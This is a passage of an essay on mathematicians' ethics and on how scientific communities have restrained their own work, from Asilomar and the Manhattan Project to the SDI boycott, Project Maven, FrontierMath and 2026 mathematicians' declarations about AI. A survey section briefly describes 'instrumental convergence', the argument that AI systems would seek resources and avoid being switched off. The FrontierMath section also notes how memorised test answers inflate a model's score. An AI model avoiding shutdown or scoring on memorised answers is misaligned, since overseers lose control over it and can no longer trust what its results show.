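Nobody has shown that teaching ethics to mathematicians changes what they do at work. Articles describe and recommend courses but have not measured their effect on graduates' later decisions. Chiodo and Bursill-Hall report that some students told them large technology companies were very impressed to hear about the course. But a company may value an applicant's interest in ethics without wanting an employee who refuses to build its products.

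The Cambridge course would be difficult to evaluate because it is voluntary. Students who volunteer for an ethics course probably cared about ethics already, so comparing them with those who stayed away would exaggerate the course's effect. Better evidence might have come from the University of New South Wales in Australia, which from the mid-1990s required every undergraduate to study professional issues and ethics in their main subject. James Franklin taught the course for mathematicians. A researcher could have compared the last students to graduate before the requirement with the first to graduate after it, but the course ended in 2012, apparently without any such study.

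Chiodo and Bursill-Hall also suggest putting ethical questions into the exercise sheets for ordinary courses. This would take little work and would reach students who would never choose a course on ethics. But it depends on the people who mark the exercises. Chiodo and Bursill-Hall warn that a colleague can undo the effect by telling students not to worry about question 4, because it's "one of those ethics questions".

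### Is there an ethics of mathematics?

Roman Kossak places himself at level 0. He started reading the Cambridge papers after the mathematician Alexandre Borovik commented on the project in a 2025 essay, *The Tool/Weapon Duality of Mathematics, revisited*. Like Borovik, the Cambridge project holds that almost any branch of mathematics can do good or harm. A sceptic can conclude from this that ethical questions concern only how mathematics is used, and that there is no ethics of mathematics itself.

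Müller, Chiodo and Franklin accept part of this. They write that Pythagoras's theorem cannot have an ethics because it is a proposition and not an action. But proving, publishing and modelling are actions. They also agree that the basic principles, such as avoiding foreseeable harm, are the same in mathematics as elsewhere. This concedes much of Kossak's argument that general ethics already covers the subject, but leaves open whether mathematicians need special help applying it.

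Kossak doubts that a course would provide that help. He points to Martin Heidegger, one of the most influential philosophers of the twentieth century, who joined the Nazi party. Kossak himself learned from people like Andrzej Zarach, his set theory teacher, who could not get an academic job in Warsaw because of his politics and later organised an underground news service. He also cites Jouko Väänänen, a Finnish logician who chaired Finland's union of conscientious objectors in the 1970s and helped relax some of the rules on military service.

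These people are impressive, but they mostly faced questions that any citizen might face. Opposing a dictatorship takes courage but doesn't require knowledge of logic, and a brave mentor may know nothing about how a sentencing model can fail. Role models can also teach the opposite lesson, as the colleague who dismisses question 4 does. Heidegger's case shows that studying philosophy does not guarantee good conduct, but few supporters of ethics courses would claim that it does.

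Kossak's argument about politics is stronger. One aim of the Cambridge project is for mathematicians to learn how to take part in policy discussions, and he asks what happens when each side brings its own mathematician. The public then has to choose between two experts whose claims it cannot check. He would put more effort into improving mathematical education for everybody, which would help people judge such disputes. That would take decades, though, and even a well-educated citizen could not inspect a model that its owner keeps secret.

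### Treating colleagues as deficient

David Pritchard (2026), in *Mathematics and Ethics*, supports teaching ethics but objects to how some of its advocates talk to their colleagues. Since 2015 he has run workshops at the University of Strathclyde for about 170 research students. He criticises what he calls a deficit model, the assumption that mathematicians would behave better if only they knew more history, read more sociology or adopted the right philosophy. He writes that grading people's level of ethical engagement does not lead to progress, though it may seem appealing.

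He thinks many mathematicians who resist these courses already have strong values. They believe in truth, beauty and the freedom of their subject, and suspect the organisers of covertly promoting rival values. He finds this resistance particularly strong among people who have lived under or escaped from totalitarian governments. Kossak, who studied in communist Poland, fits that description much better than that of a mathematician who has never thought about ethics.

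Pritchard therefore starts with what his students believe mathematics is. If they see it as an art, he might ask whether a brilliant mathematician's bad behaviour is worth tolerating for the sake of the theorems. If they see it as a language, he might ask who cannot understand it. He has also had students ask what a predictive policing model measures, what it leaves out and who made those choices.

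The Cambridge teachers had anticipated some of his complaints. They warn against using a course to criticise other mathematicians or promote a political programme. When students ask "Whose ethics?", the teachers answer "Yours!" They also call the four levels "an artificial and simplistic construct". But placing anyone who disagrees with the scheme at level 0 is a poor way to start a conversation, and it is worse to compare such people to arms dealers, as the teachers do in a passage Kossak quotes.

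Conversation seldom includes the people whom a model scores or a weapon threatens, and an employer can ignore whatever the participants decide. Pritchard accepts that some minimum standards may need collective enforcement, but he warns that formal rules can reduce ethics to compliance, so that people feel blameless once they have followed the procedure. This is a serious risk in banks, where modellers now have to document their work for regulators. The risk is smaller in mathematical societies, since the AMS's ethics committee is not allowed to invite complaints.

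## Why did some other technical communities restrain their own work?

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked researchers around the world to stop certain experiments in genetic engineering, and everyone stopped. The scientists had no more power to punish colleagues than the AMS's ethics committee has. Physicists, computer scientists, cryptographers and AI researchers have also tried to limit what they worked on or how others used it, usually with less success.

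### The biologists' pause

The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, worked with SV40, a virus that carries tumour genes. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that those genes might get into *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, which also lives in the human gut. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how Berg held off on the experiments because he could not be certain he and his staff were safe. Many newcomers to the field were biochemists who treated viruses like chemicals and did not take microbiologists' routine precautions.

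By the summer of 1973, other researchers had put an antibiotic-resistance gene into *E. coli*. Berg and ten colleagues published their letter in *Science*, asking for a pause until an international conference could assess the hazards. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recall that many scientists were dismayed but all observed the pause, which lasted seven months. James Watson, one of the eleven, later called it "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine Distillations.

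The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California. Its 155 participants included 83 from American institutions, 51 from other countries and 21 from the press, according to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). In a show of hands, an overwhelming majority agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions. The main principle was that containment should match the estimated risk. A few experiments were to wait until better containment existed. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) lists those using DNA from highly dangerous germs, those using genes for toxins, and cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products.

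In July 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned these principles into guidelines. Laboratories had to meet one of four physical standards, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and showers on exit. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. A dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so spilling a millilitre would leave about ten survivors, and spilling 10 litres about 100,000. The NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines. Congress considered several bills but passed none.

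The danger turned out to be much smaller than the biologists had feared. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and that most of the work no longer needed regulation. The case shows that a scientific community can stop work it is worried about, but not that stopping prevented a disaster. The organisers had also made agreement easier by leaving out the ethics of altering plants, animals and people, partly for lack of time and partly because those uses seemed remote. Even so, Berg told a senator in 1977 that the political argument had become "nightmarish and disastrous".

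### The atomic scientists

The physicists who built the atomic bomb foresaw a far greater danger, but hardly any stopped work. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In March 1944 he heard the project's military head, General Leslie Groves, say over dinner that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their project, and on Christmas Eve Rotblat sailed for Britain. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds at that point.

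*Rotblat Account* gives the reasons other scientists had for staying on the bomb project. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most of his colleagues had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work. His departure could not change their minds, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos made him promise not to tell anyone why he was leaving. Norbert Wiener's refusal two years after the war, by contrast, appeared in a national magazine.

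Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In June 1945 a committee of seven, led by the physicist James Franck, argued against dropping it on Japan without warning. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that only an international agreement could prevent a nuclear arms race, and that nobody would trust a country that proposed one after a surprise attack. They suggested demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the Allied countries in a desert or on a barren island. For readers who thought an arms race was inevitable, they argued that using the bomb early would start the race sooner and reduce the United States' lead. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome that lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

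The government's scientific advisers disagreed with the report, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then wrote a petition to the president. His first version asked the United States not to use atomic bombs at all in the current phase of the war, and 59 people at the laboratory signed it. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* explains that he rewrote it to attract more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), accepted that the bomb might be used if Japan had been told the surrender terms in detail and had refused them. This much weaker request got 70 signatures, including his own, only eleven more than the first version.

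A secret poll of 150 scientists at the laboratory that July shows how divided they were. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported these votes:

| Preferred course | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is most effective militarily | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a new chance to surrender | 26% |
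| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in the war | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in the war | 2% |

Most respondents wanted a demonstration first, but 87 per cent chose an option that eventually allowed full military use. The most popular option was ambiguous, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could have meant bombing a Japanese base or city.

President Truman did not see the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's page on the *Szilard Petition*. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the documents, concludes that the lists were meant for retaliation, though they don't show what happened to any particular signer.

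After the war some physicists turned to diplomacy. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein, Rotblat and eight others issued a manifesto about the danger of nuclear war. It led to the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. British Pugwash's *Pugwash history* credits the conferences with contributing to the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The conferences gave scientists from rival countries a way to exchange ideas that governments could use, but they did not require anyone to give up weapons work. The world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until 1986.

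### Physicists and "Star Wars" money

Forty years after the Chicago petition, many more physicists were willing to turn down military money. In the spring of 1985, the office running President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) started recruiting university researchers and received about three thousand inquiries. The office called the response "immediate and overwhelming", which prompted opponents at Cornell University and the University of Illinois to organise a pledge. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the text reproduced by the American Physical Society (APS). They argued that researchers who took the money would lend their universities' names to a dubious programme and help it win support in Congress. Grothendieck had seen the same form of complicity in his institute's army grant.

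Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reports that by May 1986 3,700 university faculty and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, including majorities in 59 physics departments. At Princeton, 75 per cent of the physics faculty signed, a larger share than among the mathematicians. Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research* reports that by November 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments reached by a British version had signed it. In 1988 the AMS as a body also voted to stay out of SDI.

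Physicists were more sceptical of SDI than the public was. In a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen APS members, 54 per cent called SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29 per cent disagreed. But 77 per cent favoured basic laboratory research on missile defence. The pledge therefore opposed the research more strongly than most physicists did, and some signers may have wanted mainly to send Congress a message.

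The pledge was also much easier for professors to sign than for scientists at industrial and government laboratories, who often had no say in where their funding came from. For them, signing could have amounted to a promise to resign, so they instead circulated a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. Jack Ruina was deeply worried about SDI's aims, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged "extreme caution" about restricting university research and putting pressure on colleagues. A graduate student in a department where most of the professors have signed may feel pressure to sign too, even though a pledge that someone signs freely restricts nobody else.

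The best-known individual refusal came from David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft. In May 1985 the SDI office invited him to join a panel on the computing that a missile shield would need, at $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June. He wrote in the essays he submitted with his resignation, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), that he did not object to weapons research in general and was judging only whether this system could work.

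Parnas argued that software is harder to test than most other engineered products. If a load on a bridge rises slightly, the bridge bends slightly more, so engineers can test a few loads and trust their equations for the loads in between. In a program, one changed condition can produce completely different behaviour. If that behaviour depends on 40 yes-or-no conditions, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and checking a thousand a second would take 35 years. Programmers normally make up for this by trying the software in realistic conditions and fixing what goes wrong. The shield would have had to work the first time, against weapons and decoys nobody had seen, in a battle too short for repairs. Parnas concluded that nobody could ever be confident in it.

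Parnas was the first scientist hired by the SDI office who was known to have quit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*. Some colleagues thought he had given up too early on problems the panel existed to study. The remaining experts concluded in the Eastport Study Group's *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986) that suitable software was achievable. Parnas influenced the public debate more than the panel, because his essays gave people who knew nothing about software a reason to doubt the project, whatever their politics.

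The refusals did not stop SDI. Simon Worden, an SDI official, replied that very little of its research was basic and that only a small percentage of the technical community had signed. Money also went to government laboratories, including $11.5 million for a test facility at Brookhaven. The government ended the programme in 1993 without building the shield, mainly because of cost, technical problems and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

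### The cryptographers' resolution

Academic cryptographers condemned mass surveillance less than a year after the first Snowden documents appeared, while the AMS never did. Phillip Rogaway of the University of California, Davis, proposed a statement from the floor at the International Association for Cryptologic Research's membership meeting in Copenhagen on 14 May 2014. The members accepted it unanimously, according to the minutes (IACR, 2014). It says that the membership "repudiates mass surveillance and the undermining of cryptographic solutions and standards", and calls for faster research on ways to protect privacy.

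The association could agree so easily partly because the statement did not call on anyone to leave the NSA, return a grant or stop a line of research. It called for more of the work that many members already did. The vote also represented only the people in the room. An earlier show of hands at the same meeting, on who should pay for open access, had counted 57 votes. When someone suggested the following year that the association thank Snowden, an officer replied that the membership's composition made a formal vote necessary, according to the minutes (IACR, 2015).

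Rogaway wanted much more. He argues in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (Rogaway, 2015) that cryptography is political because it determines who can read what, and so who has power over whom. He thought his field had become absorbed in elegant problems of its own making. An NSA employee who attended a cryptography conference in 1992 reported that academics were proposing no new ciphers and added, "I really don't see how things could have been better for our purposes."

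One of Rogaway's examples was fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a company do calculations on data it can't read. He thought it might never be practical, and that funding it helped surveillance agencies seem friendly to privacy. He was too pessimistic about the technology, since Apple started using a form of homomorphic encryption on its phones in 2024. His broader complaint is harder to dismiss. He observed that American weapons companies had never had trouble hiring scientists and engineers, despite the codes of ethics, and that his own computer science students almost never considered a job's social value when choosing one.

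### Google's engineers and the Pentagon

AI researchers have mostly put pressure on their own employers. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the software. By April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees had signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year, and published principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms.

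The employees had strong bargaining power because AI specialists were scarce and Google's managers valued the contract at only $9 million. But the Pentagon found other suppliers, and in 2024 it awarded the software company Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million. In February 2025 Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Its AI leaders said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The protest had changed what one company did for seven years, but it had secured only a promise that managers could withdraw.

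A similar dispute began in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic itself refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI, two of Anthropic's main competitors, signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to keep the same two limits. They saw that the Pentagon could play the companies off against one another, much as an employer can tell an objector that someone else will do the job. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar protections. More than thirty OpenAI and Google employees also backed Anthropic's legal challenge in a court filing.

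### What AI researchers say in surveys

These letters show what the most motivated employees thought. Surveys reach a wider group. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, though only 17 per cent (524 people) replied. A majority of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but few strongly opposed work on military logistics. Similarly, most of the physicists in the 1980s opposed a missile shield but accepted some other weapons. In the 2019 survey, 68 per cent also wanted a higher priority for AI safety, the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm.

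The research group AI Impacts ran a larger survey in late 2023, with 2,778 respondents and a response rate of about 15 per cent. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. About 70 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. If everyone who did not respond disagreed, only about one in ten of the researchers invited would want this. The true share is probably much higher, but the survey alone cannot show how much.

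Researchers can also agree that a danger exists without understanding it. In a study published in 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the basic argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. None of the three surveys measured what researchers did afterwards. A researcher can want more safety work and still spend their days making models more capable, just as many physicists disapproved of SDI but kept their other Pentagon grants.

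### Which conditions went with restraint

The biologists had so many advantages in 1974 that it is hard to tell which mattered most. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people who ran them knew one another. Colleagues would probably have noticed anyone who broke the pause. But having few laboratories helps only if the people in charge of them want to stop. The atomic bomb also depended on a small number of laboratories, and this made restraint harder, because one general controlled them all and could keep the scientists from talking to each other. The SDI pledge, by contrast, spread through dozens of independent departments, where each professor could decide alone.

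The biologists also thought that they and their assistants might be the first to fall ill, which made the risk hard to ignore. The danger to researchers was much clearer at Los Alamos, where two physicists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died of radiation poisoning in 1945 and 1946 after accidents with the same plutonium core. The laboratory switched such experiments from manual to remote control and went on designing bombs. After Asilomar, the biologists likewise resumed most of their work behind better barriers. Personal danger gives researchers a reason to work more safely, but making a laboratory safer doesn't prevent it from producing weapons.

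The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, a power no mathematical society has. This helps explain why restraint lasted after 1976, but not how it began, because the biologists had already observed the pause for seven months before any guidelines existed. The physicists who signed the SDI pledge had no funder supporting their restraint and were refusing government money. Funders can just as easily discourage restraint, as at Los Alamos and in SDI, where the government that paid for the research wanted the weapon.

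A limited request is easier to accept, and the biologists asked only for a temporary halt to certain experiments. Szilard's final petition was also limited, since it would have let the president use the bomb after a clear warning. But it achieved nothing, because it depended on the president changing a military plan, whereas the biologists were asking one another to stop work they controlled. The cryptographers' statement was sweeping, but it passed with no votes against because nobody had to do anything differently.

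Google's employees had power in 2018 because their skills were scarce, but people with scarce skills do not always use them to bargain. Few people could have replaced the leading physicists at Los Alamos, yet nearly all of them stayed after Germany's defeat until the bomb was finished. Employers can also decide that a contract is worth more than the staff who object to it. In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract.

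## What have mathematicians demanded of AI companies and of themselves?

Unlike the Google employees who protested against Project Nimbus, many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath, a test of AI systems, did not know who the customer was. Epoch AI, a research group, released the test in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed hundreds of unpublished problems whose answers a computer could check, and the best models solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent. The same day, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge for the first time that OpenAI had supported the project.

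In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that many contributors had known nothing about this. Epoch had asked them to sign non-disclosure agreements and keep the problems out of their email to prevent leaks, while OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six major contributors had not known that OpenAI had exclusive access. Most of them were not sure they would have taken part if they had known.

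Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted that the group had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he thought it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch would hold some back for independent checks.

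A test like this measures ability only if the model has not already learned the answers. A model that can solve 10 problems in 100 and has memorised the answers to 20 others will score 30. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. The public version of o3 scored only about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI had tested a different version in December and given it more computing power. The contributors had a good complaint even if OpenAI kept its promise, because people who don't want to help a particular company can refuse only if they know it is involved.

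### The Leiden Declaration

A broader attempt to set standards began in September 2025, when about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden. Sixteen researchers spent the next eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which they published on 2 June. One of them was Michael Harris, who had organised the *Notices* essays on the NSA. He wrote in his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner, that the group had discussed the declaration's scope at length and that its members' relations to AI were "extremely varied".

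The group listed values it wanted to preserve and ways AI threatened them. Proofs should be reliable, but AI can produce wrong arguments that look right. Authors should get credit for their ideas, but models often reuse published work without citing it. Mathematicians should decide which questions matter, but companies may draw them towards questions that suit AI. The group also objected to companies announcing results in press releases before other mathematicians could examine a paper.

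The declaration's argument about complicity depends on how companies use mathematics to train AI. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language without human help, so a company can let a model attempt huge numbers of problems and reward it for each proof that passes, for as long as the company can afford the computing. Developers hope that this training will also improve a model's reasoning about other subjects. The group warned that companies were selling some of the resulting general-purpose models for uses such as warfare and mass surveillance. A mathematician who adds a theorem to a public library of formal proofs may therefore help improve a military system without ever dealing with an army.

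This contribution is real but usually tiny, and the theorem's author has little control over it. Someone who writes test problems under contract contributes more directly, and a famous mathematician who appears in an advertisement lends approval. The declaration does not distinguish between these cases. It warns that mathematicians risk becoming "complicit" by "failing to act", which could apply to a topologist who has never worked with AI.

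The group also advised mathematicians to evaluate the ethical consequences of their research and "if necessary withdraw from harmful work". The AMS guidelines had asked only for disclosure. But the declaration does not define harmful work, so a supporter of nuclear deterrence and a pacifist could both follow the advice and make opposite decisions about the same contract. It also does not offer help to anyone who gives up a job.

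### Whom the recommendations protect

Most of the declaration's 23 recommendations concern how mathematicians do research, publish it and get credit for it, as this rough classification shows.

| Addressed to | Mainly about the profession | About both | Mainly about the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual mathematicians | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Mathematical organisations and funders | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Policymakers | 1 | 1 | 2 |
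| Total | 17 | 3 | 3 |

The three recommendations mainly about the public are to withdraw from harmful work, to regulate the AI industry and not to believe its hype. The three in the middle column are for mathematicians to explain AI results to the public, for mathematicians to consider who makes a tool and how much energy it uses, and for governments to pay for public computing. Some of these placements are debatable, since open science also benefits people outside universities, but no reasonable classification would put most of the recommendations in the last column.

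In a separate passage, the group asked that companies' collaborations with mathematicians meet the declaration's standards and that employees be free to speak openly about company policy. The group conceded that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions, so it could only appeal to companies' goodwill.

More than 130 people had signed the declaration when it came out, according to Gizmodo, and the total has since reached 4,445. Its website lists four institutional endorsements, from the International Mathematical Union (IMU), the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society and two organisations that work on computer-checked mathematics. The AMS is not on the list. The Edinburgh Mathematical Society (EMS) "welcomes" the declaration in a two-sentence notice, *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which commits it to less than an endorsement would.

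The advice to disclose AI use is the easiest to test. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, examined 152 papers that mathematicians had posted online during one week in September. He found no statement about AI in 85 of them (56 per cent). In another 53, the authors reported using AI for the mathematics itself, and in the remaining 14 they said they had used it only for tasks such as editing or not at all. He wrote to every paper's authors, and several promised to add a statement.

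De Bie also reported that Springer, a large publisher, had told his journal's editors that it would require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of the year. Of the new rules, this one most clearly matches the declaration, though many journals already had guidelines on AI and there is no evidence that the declaration caused Springer's decision. A publisher can enforce disclosure by rejecting papers, but nobody has a comparable way to enforce the advice about harmful work.

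Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who had attended the Leiden workshop, was glad that the declaration existed but did not sign it. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he agreed with almost all the advice to individuals. He doubted the recommendation to "affirm the humanity of authorship", because an OpenAI model had solved a famous problem about distances between points and no human deserved the credit. He also questioned the demand that companies get consent before training on mathematical papers. Mathematicians are usually delighted when other people learn from their work, so they need to explain why they object when a machine does.

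### The Fields medallists' letter

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Three days later, 25 Fields medallists published "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They included Pierre Deligne, whom Grothendieck had urged to resign from the IHES in 1970, and Terence Tao, who had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had come to have mixed feelings about the video and thought the situation had become much worse.

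The medallists argued that companies want solutions to famous problems because they show what a model can do, whereas mathematicians want the understanding that used to come with a solution. In the past, solving a famous problem usually required a new idea, which others then simplified and taught to students. A solution was therefore good evidence that understanding had advanced. An AI model can now produce the solution without any person learning the idea. The medallists feared that a large number of such results would discourage people from the slow work of understanding and make it harder to credit earlier authors.

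The letter was written in about a week. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, regretted the lack of time for the kind of consultation that produced the Leiden Declaration. The letter demanded urgent action from mathematicians, companies and society but did not specify what any of them should do, so a company could agree with it and change nothing. The lack of specific demands probably also made it easy to sign. By 22 September it had nearly 8,000 endorsements, far more than the police boycott letter of 2020.

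### Objections to the letter

Gowers did not sign this letter either, although he agreed that mathematics faced a crisis. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) argued that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, seek understanding largely in order to solve problems. He worried that the letter treated the first attitude as the right one, and that the community might become bitterly divided. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in 2026 and also did not sign, had described an attitude much like Gowers’s.

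This objection weakens the medallists' claim to speak for mathematicians in general, but the conflict with companies remains, because people who love solving problems also lose something when a machine solves them first. Gowers had written in July that this had happened to him twice, and that it felt like having the rug pulled from under his feet.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thought the objections would "not age well". His reply appears in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) on Proofs and Prompts, a blog where mathematicians discuss AI. He pointed out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He also compared solving famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which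 once took great skill and which satellite navigation now does for everyone.

Nguyen is right that complete understanding was never the standard, but the comparison with longitude assumes that only the answer matters. Sailors wanted to know where they were and did not mind how they found out. The medallists say that for mathematicians the explanation is the main purpose. The comparison better suits an engineer who needs to know whether an equation is reliable and doesn't care why.

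M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose reply appears with Nguyen's, agreed with the medallists about understanding but thought they had been too easy on their own profession. Universities hire by publication lists, and journals compete for new results. He found it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Gallagher (2026), in *Slow Maths*, made a similar admission as head of the French Mathematical Society. She recalled that mathematicians had been amused or even flattered when a foundation put a dollar price on a short list of problems, including Navier–Stokes.

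The computational biologist Lior Pachter made a harsher criticism, disputing the medallists' claim that mathematicians nurture students and ideas with great care. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) pointed to the lives of people whose work contributed to the theory of Navier–Stokes and related equations. Juliusz Schauder could not get a university post in Poland because of antisemitism. He asked mathematicians abroad for help after the Nazis came to power, and the Germans later killed him. Karen Uhlenbeck, who later won the Abel Prize, was told when she looked for a job after her doctorate in 1968 that "people did not hire women". Pachter also noted that only one of the 25 signatories was a woman.

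These cases show that mathematicians have often failed to live up to the values in the letter, not that the values are wrong or that companies are free to ignore them. But they undermine the suggestion that students would be safe if AI companies left mathematics alone. If mathematicians want understanding to count for more, they have to change how they hire and reward people, which they can do without a company's permission.

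Some mathematicians have proposed ways to reward understanding directly. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes that mathematicians get academic credit for an original explanation of why a theorem is true, as they now do for a new proof. Gowers had suggested that if one person gets a proof from an AI model and another works out how to explain it, the second should get most of the credit. But Gowers acknowledged that AI models may also learn to write excellent explanations. If they do, hiring committees would face the same problem again.

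### Rules for releasing results

The letter soon led to more specific demands. OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine unpaid members, including Gowers and Martin Hairer, who had signed the letter. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) wrote that it would be hypocritical to demand that companies act and then refuse to talk to them. He admitted that the companies could ignore the group or use it for publicity. Jerome Buzzi replied in a comment that if companies had been interested in academic standards, they could easily have hired mathematicians to teach them.

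In AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September after more than 600 people had answered a survey, the group asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. In case they carried on, it also set out how they should release results that nobody yet understands:

- search the literature and cite the papers in which related ideas first appeared;
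- put each result in a repository that no AI company controls;
- publish the name of the model, the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- have a computer check the proofs as far as possible;
- when releasing many results at once, state how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve;
- help pay for the work of understanding the results, through existing non-profit institutions.

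The number of failures is particularly useful to people outside mathematics. A model that solves 100 problems out of 120 is much more capable than one that solves 100 out of 10,000, but a list of successes would look the same for both.

On 6 October, a week after AGMAI published its advice, OpenAI released more than 700 papers at once. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) praised some tremendous ideas in the papers but called them "atrociously written". Calegari also said that they violated mathematicians' expectations about attribution and that some were wrong. So OpenAI had not met the standard for writing and citation that AGMAI wanted, though the group had foreseen that current models might be unable to meet it.

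The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), founded the month before, went further. AHM's *Statements* (2026) accuse OpenAI of ignoring the group's central premise, that companies should not test advanced problems on internal models, and urge mathematicians to stop working with the company. The accusation is only partly fair. OpenAI had announced on 21 September that its model had solved more than 100 open problems. Keeping the papers secret would not have undone the testing, and AGMAI wanted companies to release significant results as soon as they responsibly could.

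The association also asks more of its members than the other groups ask of theirs. According to AHM's *Members*, they promise not to give commercial AI companies labour, mathematical knowledge, advice or publicity, and not to publish mathematical texts written by AI models. They can also promise not to use AI in their research. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026) counted 1,008 members on 21 October, 654 of whom had made this extra promise. That is about an eighth of the number who endorsed the medallists' letter. But those 654 have accepted a disadvantage, because colleagues who use AI may publish faster.

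### "Don't believe the hype"

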